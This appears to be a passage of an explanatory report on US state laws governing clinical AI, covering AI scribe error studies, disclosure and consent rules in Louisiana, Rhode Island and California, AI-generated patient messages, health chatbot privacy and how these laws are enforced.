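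The federal rule has required hospitals to identify these tools and reduce their risk of discrimination since 1 May 2025. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but the decision did not affect the section on decision tools. Oakland Privacy, a citizens' group, had supported SB 503 partly because it expected federal agencies to reinterpret their discrimination rules and wanted the original intent written into state law before they did.

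HTI-1 is closer to SB 503's documentation duty. Since January 2025, companies with certified records software have had to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply, including how they tested it for fairness. The rule matters because most hospitals with predictive models get them from their records vendor. It does not apply to a company that sells a hospital separate software for reading X-rays and has no certified product.

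In December 2025 the federal health technology office proposed removing HTI-1's disclosure requirements to reduce the burden on developers. SB 503 does not depend on those requirements. Without them, a California hospital could still demand similar documents from its records vendor, but only for a system identified as carrying a risk of bias.

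## AI that records doctor visits in Louisiana, Rhode Island and California

AB 1979 and SB 503 mostly don't cover AI scribes. A scribe that only writes down a doctor's decisions probably isn't a clinical decision support system, and AB 1979 also exempts documentation that involves no professional judgment. Louisiana and Rhode Island enacted laws on scribes in June 2026. Louisiana requires clinicians to tell patients before recording them, and Rhode Island requires notice and a check of the finished note. In California, a much older law makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation without everyone's consent.

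AI scribe software is already common. According to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules* (2026), the scribe company Abridge supports more than 100 million clinical conversations a year, and Cleveland Clinic used a rival product from Ambience Healthcare in more than 3.5 million patient encounters in its first year. HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, has no specific rule on telling patients about scribes. Nearly half of 3,151 physicians in a survey by Doximity, a network for doctors, said their institution's AI policies were "still evolving". When the article appeared on 4 November, Louisiana's new law had been in force for three months and Rhode Island's for more than four.

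### From microphone to signed note

A microphone, often the one in the doctor's phone, records the visit. Speech recognition software turns the audio into a transcript, and a large language model condenses the transcript into a clinical note. The clinician corrects and signs the draft, which then becomes part of the patient's medical record.

In the first stage, the software can mishear a drug name or attribute a remark to the wrong person. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the University of California, Davis, in which the draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

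Writing the note is harder than transcribing the visit. *For the record*, a review of the technology in dentistry and other health care, explains that a transcript only has to match what people said, whereas a note requires judgment about what matters and what is safe to leave out. The language model can omit a symptom that turns out to be important or describe an examination that never took place. It also works only from sound, as Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025) point out in *Beyond human ears*, so if a patient winces when she lifts her arm and nobody remarks on it, the draft will leave it out.

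The clinician is supposed to catch errors in the AI's draft note before signing it. A wrong dose is visible on the page, but she will notice an omission only if she remembers the visit.

Visits with an interpreter are harder still for AI scribes. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) wrote five scenes in Spanish and English containing 20 deliberate interpreter mistakes, and played recordings of them to two AI scribes in August 2025. One scribe repeated 11 of the mistakes in its notes and the other repeated 12. In one scene, the doctor asked about black stools or bright red blood, both possible signs of bleeding. The interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient said no. Both scribes recorded that the patient had denied having black stools.

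A doctor who spoke no Spanish would probably have written the same thing, since she had asked about both and heard "no". The study didn't compare the scribes' notes with notes doctors wrote themselves, so it doesn't show that scribes make interpreted visits less safe. One scribe picked up a child's wheezing from the Spanish after the interpreter left it out. But the doctor's review is a weak safeguard here, because a note that repeats the interpreter's mistake matches what the doctor heard.

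### How often the drafts are wrong

Taylor and colleagues studied a trial in which 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The doctors rated 356 of the drafts for errors and judged how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it.

| Kind of error | Drafts affected | Drafts where it posed a serious risk |
|---|---|---|
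| Omission | 64 (18%) | 7 |
| Invention | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real remark wrongly included or misattributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Omissions were more common than inventions, but a larger share of the inventions were dangerous. Nineteen drafts (5.3 percent) contained an error that could have caused serious harm. One added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not planned, and another incorrectly listed the patient as having diabetes. If the sample was typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts had an error this serious.

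The sample may not have been typical, because the doctors were volunteers and most rated fewer drafts than the researchers had asked for. They also rated their own visits, usually a few hours later, so the count leaves out anything that the software omitted and the doctor forgot. The product dates from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

Doctors left 14.9 percent of drafts unedited in the 960 cases for which the vendor could supply figures. About two-thirds of the rated drafts had no errors, so a careful doctor would often have found nothing to correct. The differences between doctors are more worrying than the unedited drafts. On average, one doctor changed 1.9 percent of the words and another changed 69.3 percent. Some of that difference is probably due to writing preferences, but the doctors probably didn't all read with the same care. The researchers examined drafts, not signed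 notes, so nobody knows how many of the 19 serious errors the doctors caught.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. They found inventions in 1.47 percent of the sentences, and 44 percent of those inventions were significant enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care. This rate counts sentences, so it can't be compared directly with the 11.5 percent rate, which counts notes. If every note had 20 sentences, each with a 1.47 percent chance of containing an invention, about a quarter of notes would contain at least one. A hospital comparing vendors' claims needs to know which rate each vendor is quoting.

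Ontario's auditor general examined 20 AI scribes as part of a wider audit of the province's use of AI. *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026) reported that in simulated visits, nine of the 20 invented information and added steps to the patient's treatment plan, such as blood tests, that nobody had mentioned. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Buyers therefore can't assume that a scribe is accurate, although these figures count products and don't show how often a patient would encounter such a mistake. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, 2026) concluded that the evaluation of the scribes had been inadequate. A separate test of six scribes for family doctors, *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*,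 found omissions in all six.

### Time saved and burnout

Many doctors finish their notes at home. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* cites a survey of nearly 1,400 emergency physicians in which 31 percent said they spent more than six hours a week charting after hours.

AI scribes save clinicians a modest amount of time. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study by Rotenstein and colleagues of 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe. Adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours than non-adopters. For a doctor who sees 20 patients in that time, that is 48 seconds per patient. Total time in the electronic record fell by only 13.4 minutes, so part of the saving may have gone into other work in the record.

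Randomized trials are better evidence, because doctors who choose to adopt a scribe may differ from those who don't. Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. According to *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review of such studies, both scribes significantly reduced doctors' scores on a task load scale, by 39.9 and 31.7 points, and work exhaustion also fell. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, which probably describes the same trial, reports that note time fell by about 9.5 percent and that the scribes made clinically significant errors, which doctors had to fix. It also cites two other randomized trials in which scribes reduced exhaustion or burnout.

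The most striking drop in burnout comes from *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, in which the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent after 30 days with a scribe. This is weaker evidence because the study had no comparison group, and after only 30 days, some of the improvement may be due to novelty. The review that covers Lukac's trial rated the certainty of the evidence on scribes as limited, partly because most of it concerns two products, Abridge and DAX Copilot. The review's pooled estimate of time saved was compatible with no saving.

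Scribes probably make the work less tiring and save a little time. Clinicians in the 30-day study were also more likely to agree that they could fit in extra patients if there was an urgent need. A hospital might therefore fill the saved time with appointments, leaving its doctors less time to check the drafts.

### Louisiana's spoken disclosure

The Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 649* (2026) requires a licensed health care professional who wants to use AI to transcribe all or part of a visit to tell the patient aloud about the recording tool before turning it on. The act's only other operative sentence sets out the consequences of a violation.

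The duty falls on the individual professional, not the hospital. It applies to everyone with a health care license under Title 37 of Louisiana's statutes, including doctors, nurses, dentists, physical therapists and social workers, according to the law firm AGG's *Louisiana Requires Verbal Disclosure Before AI-Assisted Recording of Patient Encounters*. The firm also notes that the wording is broad enough to cover transcription features built into electronic records and telehealth software.

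A sign in the waiting room does not satisfy the Act, because the disclosure must be spoken. A receptionist's announcement probably doesn't either, since a receptionist holds no license under Title 37. A disclosure by a nurse is more likely to comply, although a cautious doctor would repeat it.

The Louisiana Legislature's official summary, the *Résumé Digest* (2026), describes disclosure "prior to an appointment or treatment". The Act itself requires disclosure by the start of the recording, so a doctor may turn on an AI scribe partway through a visit if she tells the patient first.

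Representative Stephanie Berault's original version of the Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 475* (2026) was much stronger. It required the patient's verbal consent, and if the patient refused, the professional had to continue the appointment without AI transcription. The House Committee on Health and Welfare removed both the consent requirement and the opt-out in April, according to the list of amendments that the Legislature attached to the next version, which gives no reason for the change.

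The Senate added the second sentence in May. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Summary of Senate Amendments* (2026) describes the addition as two changes, one allowing licensing boards to discipline violators and the other granting them civil immunity. Nobody in either chamber voted against the bill on final passage. The governor signed it on 2 June, and it took effect on 1 August 2026. The bill's official history, the Louisiana Legislature's *HB475* (2026), still carries an incorrect caption stating that providers must obtain consent.

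A professional who fails to disclose "may" face discipline from her licensing board, so a board can choose not to punish a first lapse. AGG considers it unclear whether the boards will wait for complaints or check compliance on their own. Complaints may be rare, because patients who aren't told about a recording may never learn of it.

The immunity protects a violator from civil liability unless she was grossly negligent or acted willfully. Gross negligence is carelessness far more extreme than an ordinary failure to take reasonable care. A doctor who forgets the disclosure once is almost certainly immune, but one who knowingly skips it because patients ask too many questions is not, because she acted willfully. It is less clear whether a doctor who forgets every day for a year would be immune.

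Act 649 creates no damages of its own, so even if a doctor loses the immunity, the patient would still need another ground for a lawsuit, such as invasion of privacy. Louisiana's general recording law would rarely help the patient, because it lets people record conversations they take part in.

The immunity is also badly drafted. It covers a professional "who violates" the section but does not specify the kind of liability. For example, a doctor might forget to tell a patient about the AI scribe, then sign its note without reading it and miss a wrong dose. Read literally, the Act might protect her from a malpractice claim over the dose because she broke the disclosure rule. A colleague who made the same mistake after a proper disclosure would have no such protection. A court would probably avoid this absurd result by limiting the immunity to harm from the missing disclosure. AGG likewise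 warns against treating the provision as a comprehensive safe harbor.

Act 649 does not specify what happens when a patient objects. *This Encounter is Being Recorded* (Tran, 2026), a guide for doctors insured by the malpractice insurer LAMMICO, concludes that a provider may legally record after the disclosure even if the patient objects. It advises each organization to decide in advance whether to turn the tool off, explain it further or end the visit. Hospitals therefore have considerable power over how objections are handled, although the law gives them no duties.

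### Rhode Island's notice and review

Rhode Island's law imposes a broader duty but gives almost no detail. The operative section, which the legal blog Data Protection Report reproduces in full, requires providers and facilities that use AI to document in-person or telehealth visits to "notify patients of the use of ..." and to review the documentation for accuracy after the visit. Unlike Louisiana's Act, it applies to hospitals as well as individual professionals.

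The February text of the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Use of Artificial Intelligence by Healthcare Providers Notification Act* (2026) required only the notice, not the review. In March the state's health director, Jerome Larkin (2026), wrote to a Senate committee that AI documentation was already common in Rhode Island, and suggested making the provider responsible for checking it. Legislators added a review duty, but they gave it to "providers and healthcare facilities" without naming the clinician who saw the patient. A hospital might therefore argue that a records clerk can do the review. That would defeat the purpose of the rule, because a clerk can spot an impossible dose but can't tell whether the patient mentioned chest pain.

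Rhode Island's law almost certainly took effect on 22 June 2026. The February text made the act effective on passage. According to the history in FastDemocracy's *Use of Artificial Intelligence by Healthcare Providers Notification Act* (2026), the Senate bill reached the governor on 18 June and he signed it on 22 June. Two law firms, Orrick in its *Rhode Island* tracker and Nixon Peabody, also give 22 June as the effective date. Data Protection Report gives 16 June, two days before the bill reached the governor.

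They also differ on opting out. JUCM's *States Adopt Varied AI Scribe Laws* states that Rhode Island requires an opt-out process, but the operative section of the law contains no opt-out. The claim probably comes from a press release, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Law sponsored by Sen. Lauria, Rep. Tanzi requires disclosure of AI use* (2026), in which Senator Pamela Lauria, the nurse practitioner who sponsored the bill, said that patients would "have the option to opt-out". The ACLU of Rhode Island's *Testimony on 26-S 2570* (2026) is more carefully worded, stating that a patient who knows about the AI can "even ask to opt-out". The law does not require the provider to agree to that request.

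The section also does not prescribe wording for the notice or require that it be spoken, so a line on an intake form might be enough. It does not state that the notice must come before the visit, although a later notice would be of little use to a patient who wanted to object. Orrick lists the penalties as "Not Specified".

The phrase "for that sole purpose" can be read two ways. Data Protection Report takes it to mean that providers must give notice only about documentation, not about other uses such as AI that reads X-rays. A hospital might instead argue that the law doesn't cover an AI scribe that also suggests billing codes, because it does more than document. The first reading is better, because the second would exempt a product for doing more with the patient's words.

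On the same day, Rhode Island's governor signed an act on AI in mental health care. The House version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026), requires written, revocable consent for some uses of AI when a therapy session is recorded or transcribed. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

That rule may not apply to ordinary AI scribes, because it refers to AI "designed to simulate emotional attachment, bonding, or dependency" and to AI companions, terms that don't describe note-taking software. But the act also treats therapy notes as a kind of supplementary support and allows therapists to use AI only if they meet the consent provision. Nixon Peabody's summary describes written consent as necessary when AI assists in recorded sessions, without limiting this to companions. A therapist can avoid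 the question by getting signed consent.

### Consent to recording in California

Section 632 of California's Penal Code, which dates from 1967, forbids recording a confidential communication without the consent of all parties, whether they are in the same room or on the phone. A violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500 and up to a year in jail, or more in serious cases. Under section 637.2, a person who was recorded illegally can sue for $5,000 per violation or three times the actual damage, whichever is greater, and does not have to prove any actual damage.

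In *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that a conversation is confidential if a party reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it. A conversation with a doctor in a closed room clearly meets that test, whether or not the patient expects the doctor to tell a colleague what she said.

Consent does not require a signature. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the same court explained that a business does not violate the law if it tells callers at the start that it is recording, because a caller who stays on the line cannot reasonably expect the call to go unrecorded. By the same reasoning, a patient who keeps talking after hearing a clear explanation of the scribe has probably consented.

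California's rule works much like Louisiana's for patients who don't object. If a patient does object, a Louisiana doctor may keep recording, but a California doctor who did so would be recording without the consent of all parties and would risk a lawsuit and prosecution.

California's rule also protects everyone else who takes part in the conversation, so the doctor needs consent from a participating relative or interpreter. Act 649 requires disclosure only to the patient, although Tran advises Louisiana practices to consider other people in the room. Another new Louisiana law, Act 965, requires notice to every participant, but only when someone uses a device worn as eyeglasses to record a direct conversation.

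Patients have begun to use the California law against hospitals. In November 2025, Jose Saucedo filed a proposed class action in San Diego against Sharp HealthCare, a local hospital system. He alleges that Sharp used Abridge's scribe to record his appointment without his knowledge, but that his medical record included a statement that he had been told about the recording and had agreed to it.

If the allegation is true, the note's record of consent was itself an error. Tran recommends that Louisiana clinicians add a short chart entry confirming that they made the disclosure. This is sensible if a person writes the entry after making the disclosure. If the software inserts the same sentence in every note, the entry doesn't prove that the disclosure was made, and a patient who remembers no disclosure can use it to show that the hospital's records are unreliable.

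A California hospital that recorded 10,000 visits without consent could owe $50 million, at $5,000 per visit. Courts may reduce or refuse such awards, and a class action can fail if judges find that consent varies too much from patient to patient. But the risk still gives California hospitals a stronger financial reason to ask for consent than anything in the Louisiana or Rhode Island laws.

The vendor may also face claims. Section 631 of the Penal Code, on wiretapping, forbids outsiders from listening in on a communication without everyone's consent. In *Ambriz v. Google*, a federal judge in California ruled in February 2025 that a lawsuit over AI that monitored customer service calls could proceed. The judge treated Google as an outsider rather than the call center's tool because the plaintiffs alleged that it was capable of using the calls to improve its own products. Other judges have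 asked whether the vendor actually used the data. Although *Ambriz* concerned customer service calls, patients could make the same argument against a scribe company that may train its models on their conversations. A hospital can lower the risk by forbidding such training in its contract and telling patients that an outside company processes the recording.

### The three states compared

| | Louisiana | Rhode Island | California |
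|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The licensed professional | Providers and facilities | Anyone who records |
| What the patient hears | That the professional is using a recording tool, in speech, before it starts | That AI documents the visit, in any form | Enough to consent to the recording |
| Can the patient refuse? | No legal right | No legal right | Yes, the recording |
| Who checks the note? | Act 649 names nobody | The provider or facility | The recording law names nobody |

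In all three states, a clinician who signs an inaccurate note can still be held responsible under the ordinary standard of care. PYMNTS cites California's rule requiring a disclaimer on AI-written messages that no clinician has read, but that rule does not govern recordings.

A California patient can refuse the recording, but section 632 does not require the clinic to see her without it. Outside an emergency, a clinic could try to make the scribe a condition of the appointment, and a patient who had waited three months for a specialist would probably agree. In Louisiana, Berault's original bill would have required the appointment to go ahead even if the patient refused.

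### Whether notice protects a patient who cannot refuse

The argument for requiring only notice, without a legal right to refuse, is that most of the benefit comes from the patient knowing that an AI scribe is recording the visit. She can then ask who keeps the audio and for how long. She can also ask the doctor to turn the scribe off, and many will, since few want to argue with a patient about it. And she has a reason to read her note afterward, when she may be the only person who notices an error such as a diagnosis of diabetes she doesn't have.

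It works less well for the patients who most need protection. Someone who wants to talk about drug use or a violent partner may not trust a recording, even if the doctor promises to delete it. If the doctor keeps recording, she can protect herself only by not mentioning the subject. She then gets worse care than she would have had from a doctor who typed the notes, or from one who used the scribe without telling her, though in the latter case she would have lost her privacy without knowing it.

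A right to refuse would also be a small burden on hospitals. If a scribe saves 48 seconds per patient on average, a doctor with one refusal a day loses less than a minute. The loss is probably somewhat higher, because a doctor used to the scribe may be slow without it, and long visits take more writing than short ones. Even so, there seems to be little practical need to record patients who refuse. Hospitals in Louisiana and Rhode Island can let patients refuse without waiting for a new law.

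An opt-out doesn't help patients who agree to be recorded, and they will usually be the majority. Their main risk is an error in the note, so Rhode Island's review rule is more useful to them, even though it has no stated penalty. Hospitals can't directly observe whether doctors read the drafts, so they have to look at how much doctors edit them. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the share of drafts that go unedited over time. One unedited draft means little, but if a doctor who used to correct a tenth of the words now signs hundreds of notes without changing any, the hospital should compare a few of those notes with the recordings before deleting them.

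## AI that writes or talks to patients in California

AI scribes write for doctors, but hospitals also use generative AI to write and talk to patients. AB 3030, a 2024 law, has regulated this use since January 2025. Many patients also ask questions of chatbots that hospitals don't run. From 2027, AB 1979 will apply California's medical privacy law to some of the companies behind those chatbots.

### The disclaimer rule

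AB 3030 applies to the same four kinds of provider as the 2026 laws. When one of them uses generative AI to produce a written or spoken message about a patient's health, the message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human. Under the enacted text, in AGORA's *California AB 3030 (AI Health Care Services)*, the place of the disclaimer depends on the medium:

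- Letters, emails and other occasional messages must show it prominently at the beginning.
- Online chats must display it throughout.
- Phone calls and other audio must include it in speech at the start and again at the end.
- Videos must display it throughout.

Messages about appointments, billing and other administrative matters need no disclaimer. The law covers only generative AI, so a clinic can also send a fixed-text screening reminder without one, even if a predictive model chose the recipients.

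Some exchanges are hard to classify. If a patient and a clinic's software trade six messages over two days, the exchange might count as six occasional messages or one continuous chat. A cautious clinic would put the disclaimer at the top of each message and also keep it on the screen.

The law exempts any message that a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed". Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024) describes this as a review before the message goes out. The law doesn't specify the timing, but a letter needs its disclaimer when the clinic sends it, so a later review would make little sense. The exemption is therefore of little use for live chats and phone calls, where the software answers within seconds.

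AB 3030 does not define "reviewed." It doesn't require the reviewer to be the patient's own doctor, open the patient's chart or record what they checked. Read literally, the law would let a physical therapist review a message about a heart drug.

### The incentive to review quickly

If a doctor gets 40 AI-drafted replies to patients a day, checking each one against the chart for two minutes would take her 80 minutes, while glancing at each for ten seconds would take less than seven. Either way, the hospital could leave out the disclaimer and argue that she had read and reviewed the replies. AB 3030 gives a hospital that wants its messages to seem personal a reason to show every draft to a clinician, which is good for patients, but no reason to give her enough time to check them.

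The quality of review would probably vary a lot. In the AI scribe trial at the University of California, Davis, some doctors edited their drafts far more than others, even though they were checking notes on recent visits. A doctor answering a message from a patient she last saw months ago remembers less about the patient, so her review may well be worse.

A patient who gets a poorly reviewed message is arguably worse off than one who gets an unreviewed message with a disclaimer. The disclaimer would have warned him to be careful and told him whom to call. Without it, he gets the same text under his doctor's name and has more reason to trust it.

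There is still a good case for the exemption. If every message needed the same disclaimer, a reply a doctor had largely rewritten would look like one nobody had reviewed. Patients might learn to ignore the warning, and hospitals would have less reason to pay for review. A supporter quoted in an analysis by the Medical Board of California (2024) argued that the bill would help build public trust in generative AI, and a warning that patients ignore would do little to build it.

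With a label such as "drafted by AI and checked by Dr. Lee," patients would know that AI was used, and clinicians would still have an incentive to review the draft. AB 3030 doesn't require this label for reviewed messages, but hospitals can add it. They could also record how long each draft stays open and have a second clinician recheck a sample.

A disclaimer does not make a chatbot's message lawful. From 2027, a clinic could breach AB 1979's ban on AI that performs licensed functions independently if its chatbot tells a patient to change an insulin dose, even if the disclaimer stays on screen throughout the conversation.

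The Medical Board and the Osteopathic Medical Board can act against physicians who break the disclaimer rule. Hospitals and clinics face the state's ordinary enforcement against licensed facilities, and *California AB 3030* (Wrigley, 2024) lists civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and permit suspension or revocation. The two boards planned to take complaints through their websites, according to Morgan Lewis. But a patient who receives a message with no disclaimer usually can't tell whether AI wrote it or whether anyone read it first, so few patients are likely to know they have grounds to complain.

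### Why privacy law missed health apps

HIPAA protects health information only when it is held by health care providers, insurers or the businesses that handle tasks such as billing for them. It covers a blood test result in the hospital's computer, but if the patient downloads the result and gives it to an app, HIPAA usually doesn't cover the app company's copy because the company isn't one of these organizations.

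California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act (CMIA) had a similar gap, because its definition of medical information depends partly on who holds the information or where it came from. Legislators closed the gap for mental health apps in 2022 and for reproductive and sexual health apps in 2023 by treating the companies that offer these apps as providers of health care.

Chatbots made the gap more important. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, inviting users to connect their medical records and reporting that hundreds of millions of people asked ChatGPT health questions each week. In the June hearing transcribed by CalMatters, Mia Bonta told senators that such tools were starting to operate more like doctors than chatbots.

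Bonta first argued that the CMIA already covered health chatbots because it applies to software designed to maintain medical information. Assembly privacy committee staff disagreed, arguing that what a user tells a company that isn't a health care provider is not medical information. Their objection is strong for symptoms that a user types in, but weaker for imported hospital records, because the CMIA's definition includes information "derived from" a provider. The committee avoided the dispute by naming chatbots explicitly.

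Under the final text, a business that offers a health care chatbot to consumers counts as a provider of health care under the CMIA if the chatbot's purpose is to help them manage their health information, or to diagnose, treat or manage a medical condition. It does not become a provider under any other law, so OpenAI would not need an AB 3030 disclaimer on ChatGPT Health's answers. A hospital that used the same model to write to its patients would need one.

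### What the CMIA forbids

A provider generally may not disclose a patient's medical information without authorization, apart from exceptions such as court orders, according to Legalfina's *Section § 56.10*. The CMIA also generally forbids providers to sell medical information or use it for marketing or anything else that isn't necessary to provide the patient's health care, according to the Medical Board of California. A provider could not sell an advertiser a list of users who had asked about depression unless those users had authorized the sale. Whether a provider could train a new model on their conversations is less certain, but such training doesn't seem necessary to answer their questions.

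The penalties, in Legalfina's *Section § 56.35* and the sections that follow it, depend mostly on intent:

| Violation | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Negligent release of records | Each person affected can sue for $1,000 without proving harm, plus any actual damages |
| Negligent disclosure | Fine of up to $2,500 per violation |
| Knowing and willful disclosure or use | Fine of up to $25,000 per violation |
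| Knowing or willful use for financial gain | Fine of up to $250,000 per violation, plus loss of the proceeds |
| Any violation that causes a patient economic loss or injury | Misdemeanor |

The fines in the table apply to companies, and licensed professionals face lower limits for their first violations. The attorney general, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can sue for the penalties. A patient who suffers economic loss or injury from an unlawful disclosure can also recover compensation, up to $3,000 in punitive damages, and up to $1,000 in attorney's fees. Micheli (2026) gave the same limits in June in *Violations of Medical Confidentiality Laws*.

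The $1,000 claims may matter most for a large chatbot company. If its carelessness let outsiders read the health conversations of 100,000 users, the claims could total $100 million. A hospital can sometimes avoid these awards by showing, among other things, that it took proper precautions and that the records went only to another organization covered by HIPAA, but a chatbot company outside HIPAA can't use that defense.

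The CMIA also limits a company's terms of use. A provider may not require patients to sign away the confidentiality of their records to receive health care, and most waivers of CMIA rights are unenforceable. A chatbot company that the law treats as a provider would find it awkward to argue that it doesn't provide health care.

### Which chatbots count

AB 1979 defines a health care chatbot as generative AI that holds adaptive, human-like conversations, uses a consumer's health information to facilitate or support health services, and "is marketed as facilitating or supporting health services to a consumer". Companies have the most control over the marketing condition.

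ChatGPT Health probably meets this definition. OpenAI's announcement described the product as "supporting, not replacing, care from clinicians". The company presumably meant to make clear that the software isn't a doctor, but its wording is close to the law's. The April draft covered only chatbots marketed as "facilitating" health services, and legislators later added "supporting". Denying that a product diagnoses anyone also does little to exempt it, because helping users manage their health information is enough to meet the definition.

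At the other extreme, the chatbot provision doesn't apply to a general chatbot whose maker never markets it for health. This holds even if a user pastes in a blood test, asks what it means, and gets the same answer a dedicated health product would give.

The harder case is a general chatbot that lets users connect their medical records the same way they connect email and calendars. The company could argue that it markets a general assistant, but it has to give people some reason to share their records, and a screen that offers to explain test results or prepare them for an appointment looks like marketing for a health service. Its argument would be stronger if the setting only listed the hospital's records among other sources of files. Even then, the older provision on software that maintains medical information might cover the chatbot, as Bonta originally argued.

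The CMIA's definition of "marketing" generally excludes messages that nobody else pays the company to send, so a company's advertisements for its own chatbot would usually not count. If courts applied that definition to "marketed", AB 1979 would not cover most of the chatbots it was written for. Courts will probably give the word its ordinary meaning instead.

It is also unclear how much of a product the law covers. OpenAI keeps health conversations separate from other chats. If the health section counts as a separate system, the CMIA may not protect a user's question about a lump in an ordinary chat. If ChatGPT as a whole is the system, the CMIA would protect that question wherever the user typed it.

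A company could try to avoid the law by removing health language from its advertising while keeping the same features, but it would lose some customers. Legislators could have covered any chatbot that accepts medical records. That rule would be harder to avoid, but it would apply to almost every chatbot that can read an uploaded file.

Even a chatbot that clearly qualifies may hold some information that the CMIA doesn't protect. When legislators covered mental health and reproductive health apps, they added the information those apps collect to the CMIA's definition of medical information. AB 1979 defines "health care chatbot information" broadly enough to include wellness data and the chatbot's own inferences, but GovBuddy's copy of the final text doesn't add it to the definition of medical information. The CMIA also defines a patient as someone who has received health care services from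 a provider. Imported hospital records easily fit both definitions, but a healthy user's sleep data might fit neither. A court would probably try to avoid a reading that left chatbot users with little protection, however.

### Chatbots that pose as clinicians or as people

AB 489, Bonta's 2025 bill, deals with chatbots that imply they hold a health care license. California already barred people from using titles and letters that falsely suggest they have one. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), an analysis of the July version, explains that the bill applied those rules to anyone who develops or deploys AI that uses such terms in its advertising or functions. A company therefore can't call its chatbot "Nurse Maya, RN", whether it sells the chatbot to hospitals or directly to the public.

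The California Medical Association supported AB 489, and its president said in a statement from the Office of Assemblymember Mia Bonta (2025) that the bill allowed AI to enhance health care while safeguarding trust. According to the same statement, children overestimate what AI systems can do and tell them private things. AB 489 helps if a child trusts a chatbot because of a false title, but it doesn't stop an honestly labeled chatbot from giving bad advice.

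AB 1609, a 2026 law on customer service, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They may not present a customer service chatbot as human, and they must disclose that it is AI if a reasonable person would probably be misled. When a customer asks for a human during business hours, the business must make a good faith effort to connect one within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but customers can't sue under the law.

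Hospitals are largely exempt from AB 1609. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), excludes their communications about patient care, scheduling, referrals, billing, insurance and related administration, so it covers little other hospital communication beyond matters such as the gift shop. The exemption applies only to licensed hospitals, so a medical group with enough revenue would still have to follow AB 1609 when a patient calls about a bill. It is less clear whether AB 1609 applies to a shared call center that books appointments for both a hospital and a medical group.

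A hospital's booking line can therefore fall outside all of these laws. AB 3030 doesn't cover scheduling, AB 1609 exempts it, and AB 489 applies only if the software implies that it holds a license. An older California law against deceptive bots mainly concerns sales. A hospital might lawfully use a human-sounding voice to book appointments without telling callers that it is AI. But if a caller mentions chest pain and the software starts discussing it, AB 3030 applies because the conversation is about the patient's health. That law requires a disclaimer at the start of an audio interaction, so a hospital that can't keep its booking software off medical subjects should start every call with one.

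## Who can enforce the duties and who pays when a patient is harmed

AB 1979 and SB 503 impose duties on hospitals that use clinical AI, but neither law gives a state agency the power to fine a hospital for breaching them. AB 1979 names a regulator for doctors and lets licensing boards seek court orders against unlicensed practice, while SB 503 names no enforcer. A hospital is therefore more likely to face a lawsuit from an injured patient than action by the state, and most of the law the patient would rely on predates both acts.

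### The enforcement clause in AB 1979

In GovBuddy's copy of the final text, the clause places a violation "by a physician" under the Medical Board or the Osteopathic Medical Board. If a violation amounts to practicing a health profession without a license, the board for that profession may ask a court for an injunction or restraining order. Boards and enforcement agencies also keep any other remedy the law already gives them.

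The first part fits poorly with the rest of the law because AB 1979's duties bind health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices, so they most clearly apply to a physician who runs an office. A doctor in solo practice who lets software prescribe for her patients could lose her license, but the Medical Board couldn't revoke a hospital's license for the same violation because it doesn't license hospitals. The board could try to discipline a medical director who approved the hospital's software, but it would have to show that a duty on a "health facility" also binds her.

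Farouk had called the hospital's responsibility for clinicians' judgment an "accountability mismatch". The final law has a different mismatch, because it places the duty on the hospital but names a disciplinary body only for doctors who violate it.

The second part can apply to a hospital, but only for some breaches. If a hospital's software reads X-rays and sends patients home without a radiologist, the hospital has arguably practiced medicine without a license, and the Medical Board could ask a judge to stop it. If an unlicensed assistant follows software's instructions to carry out a nursing assessment, the nursing board could do the same. But a hospital that gives its doctors ten seconds for each alert is not practicing without a license, because licensed doctors still make the decisions. The clause names nobody who can act against the hospital for that breach, even though the breach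 is central to the law's main duty.

Court orders are also slow and expensive. The Medical Board of California expected only minor costs from an earlier version of AB 1979, but warned of "possible major litigation costs" if it sought an injunction. Assembly Appropriations Committee staff reported that most licensing boards expected more complaints but couldn't estimate how many, because nobody had data on the frequency of AI violations. Complaints may be a poor measure of how often violations occur, since patients rarely know what software contributed to their care.

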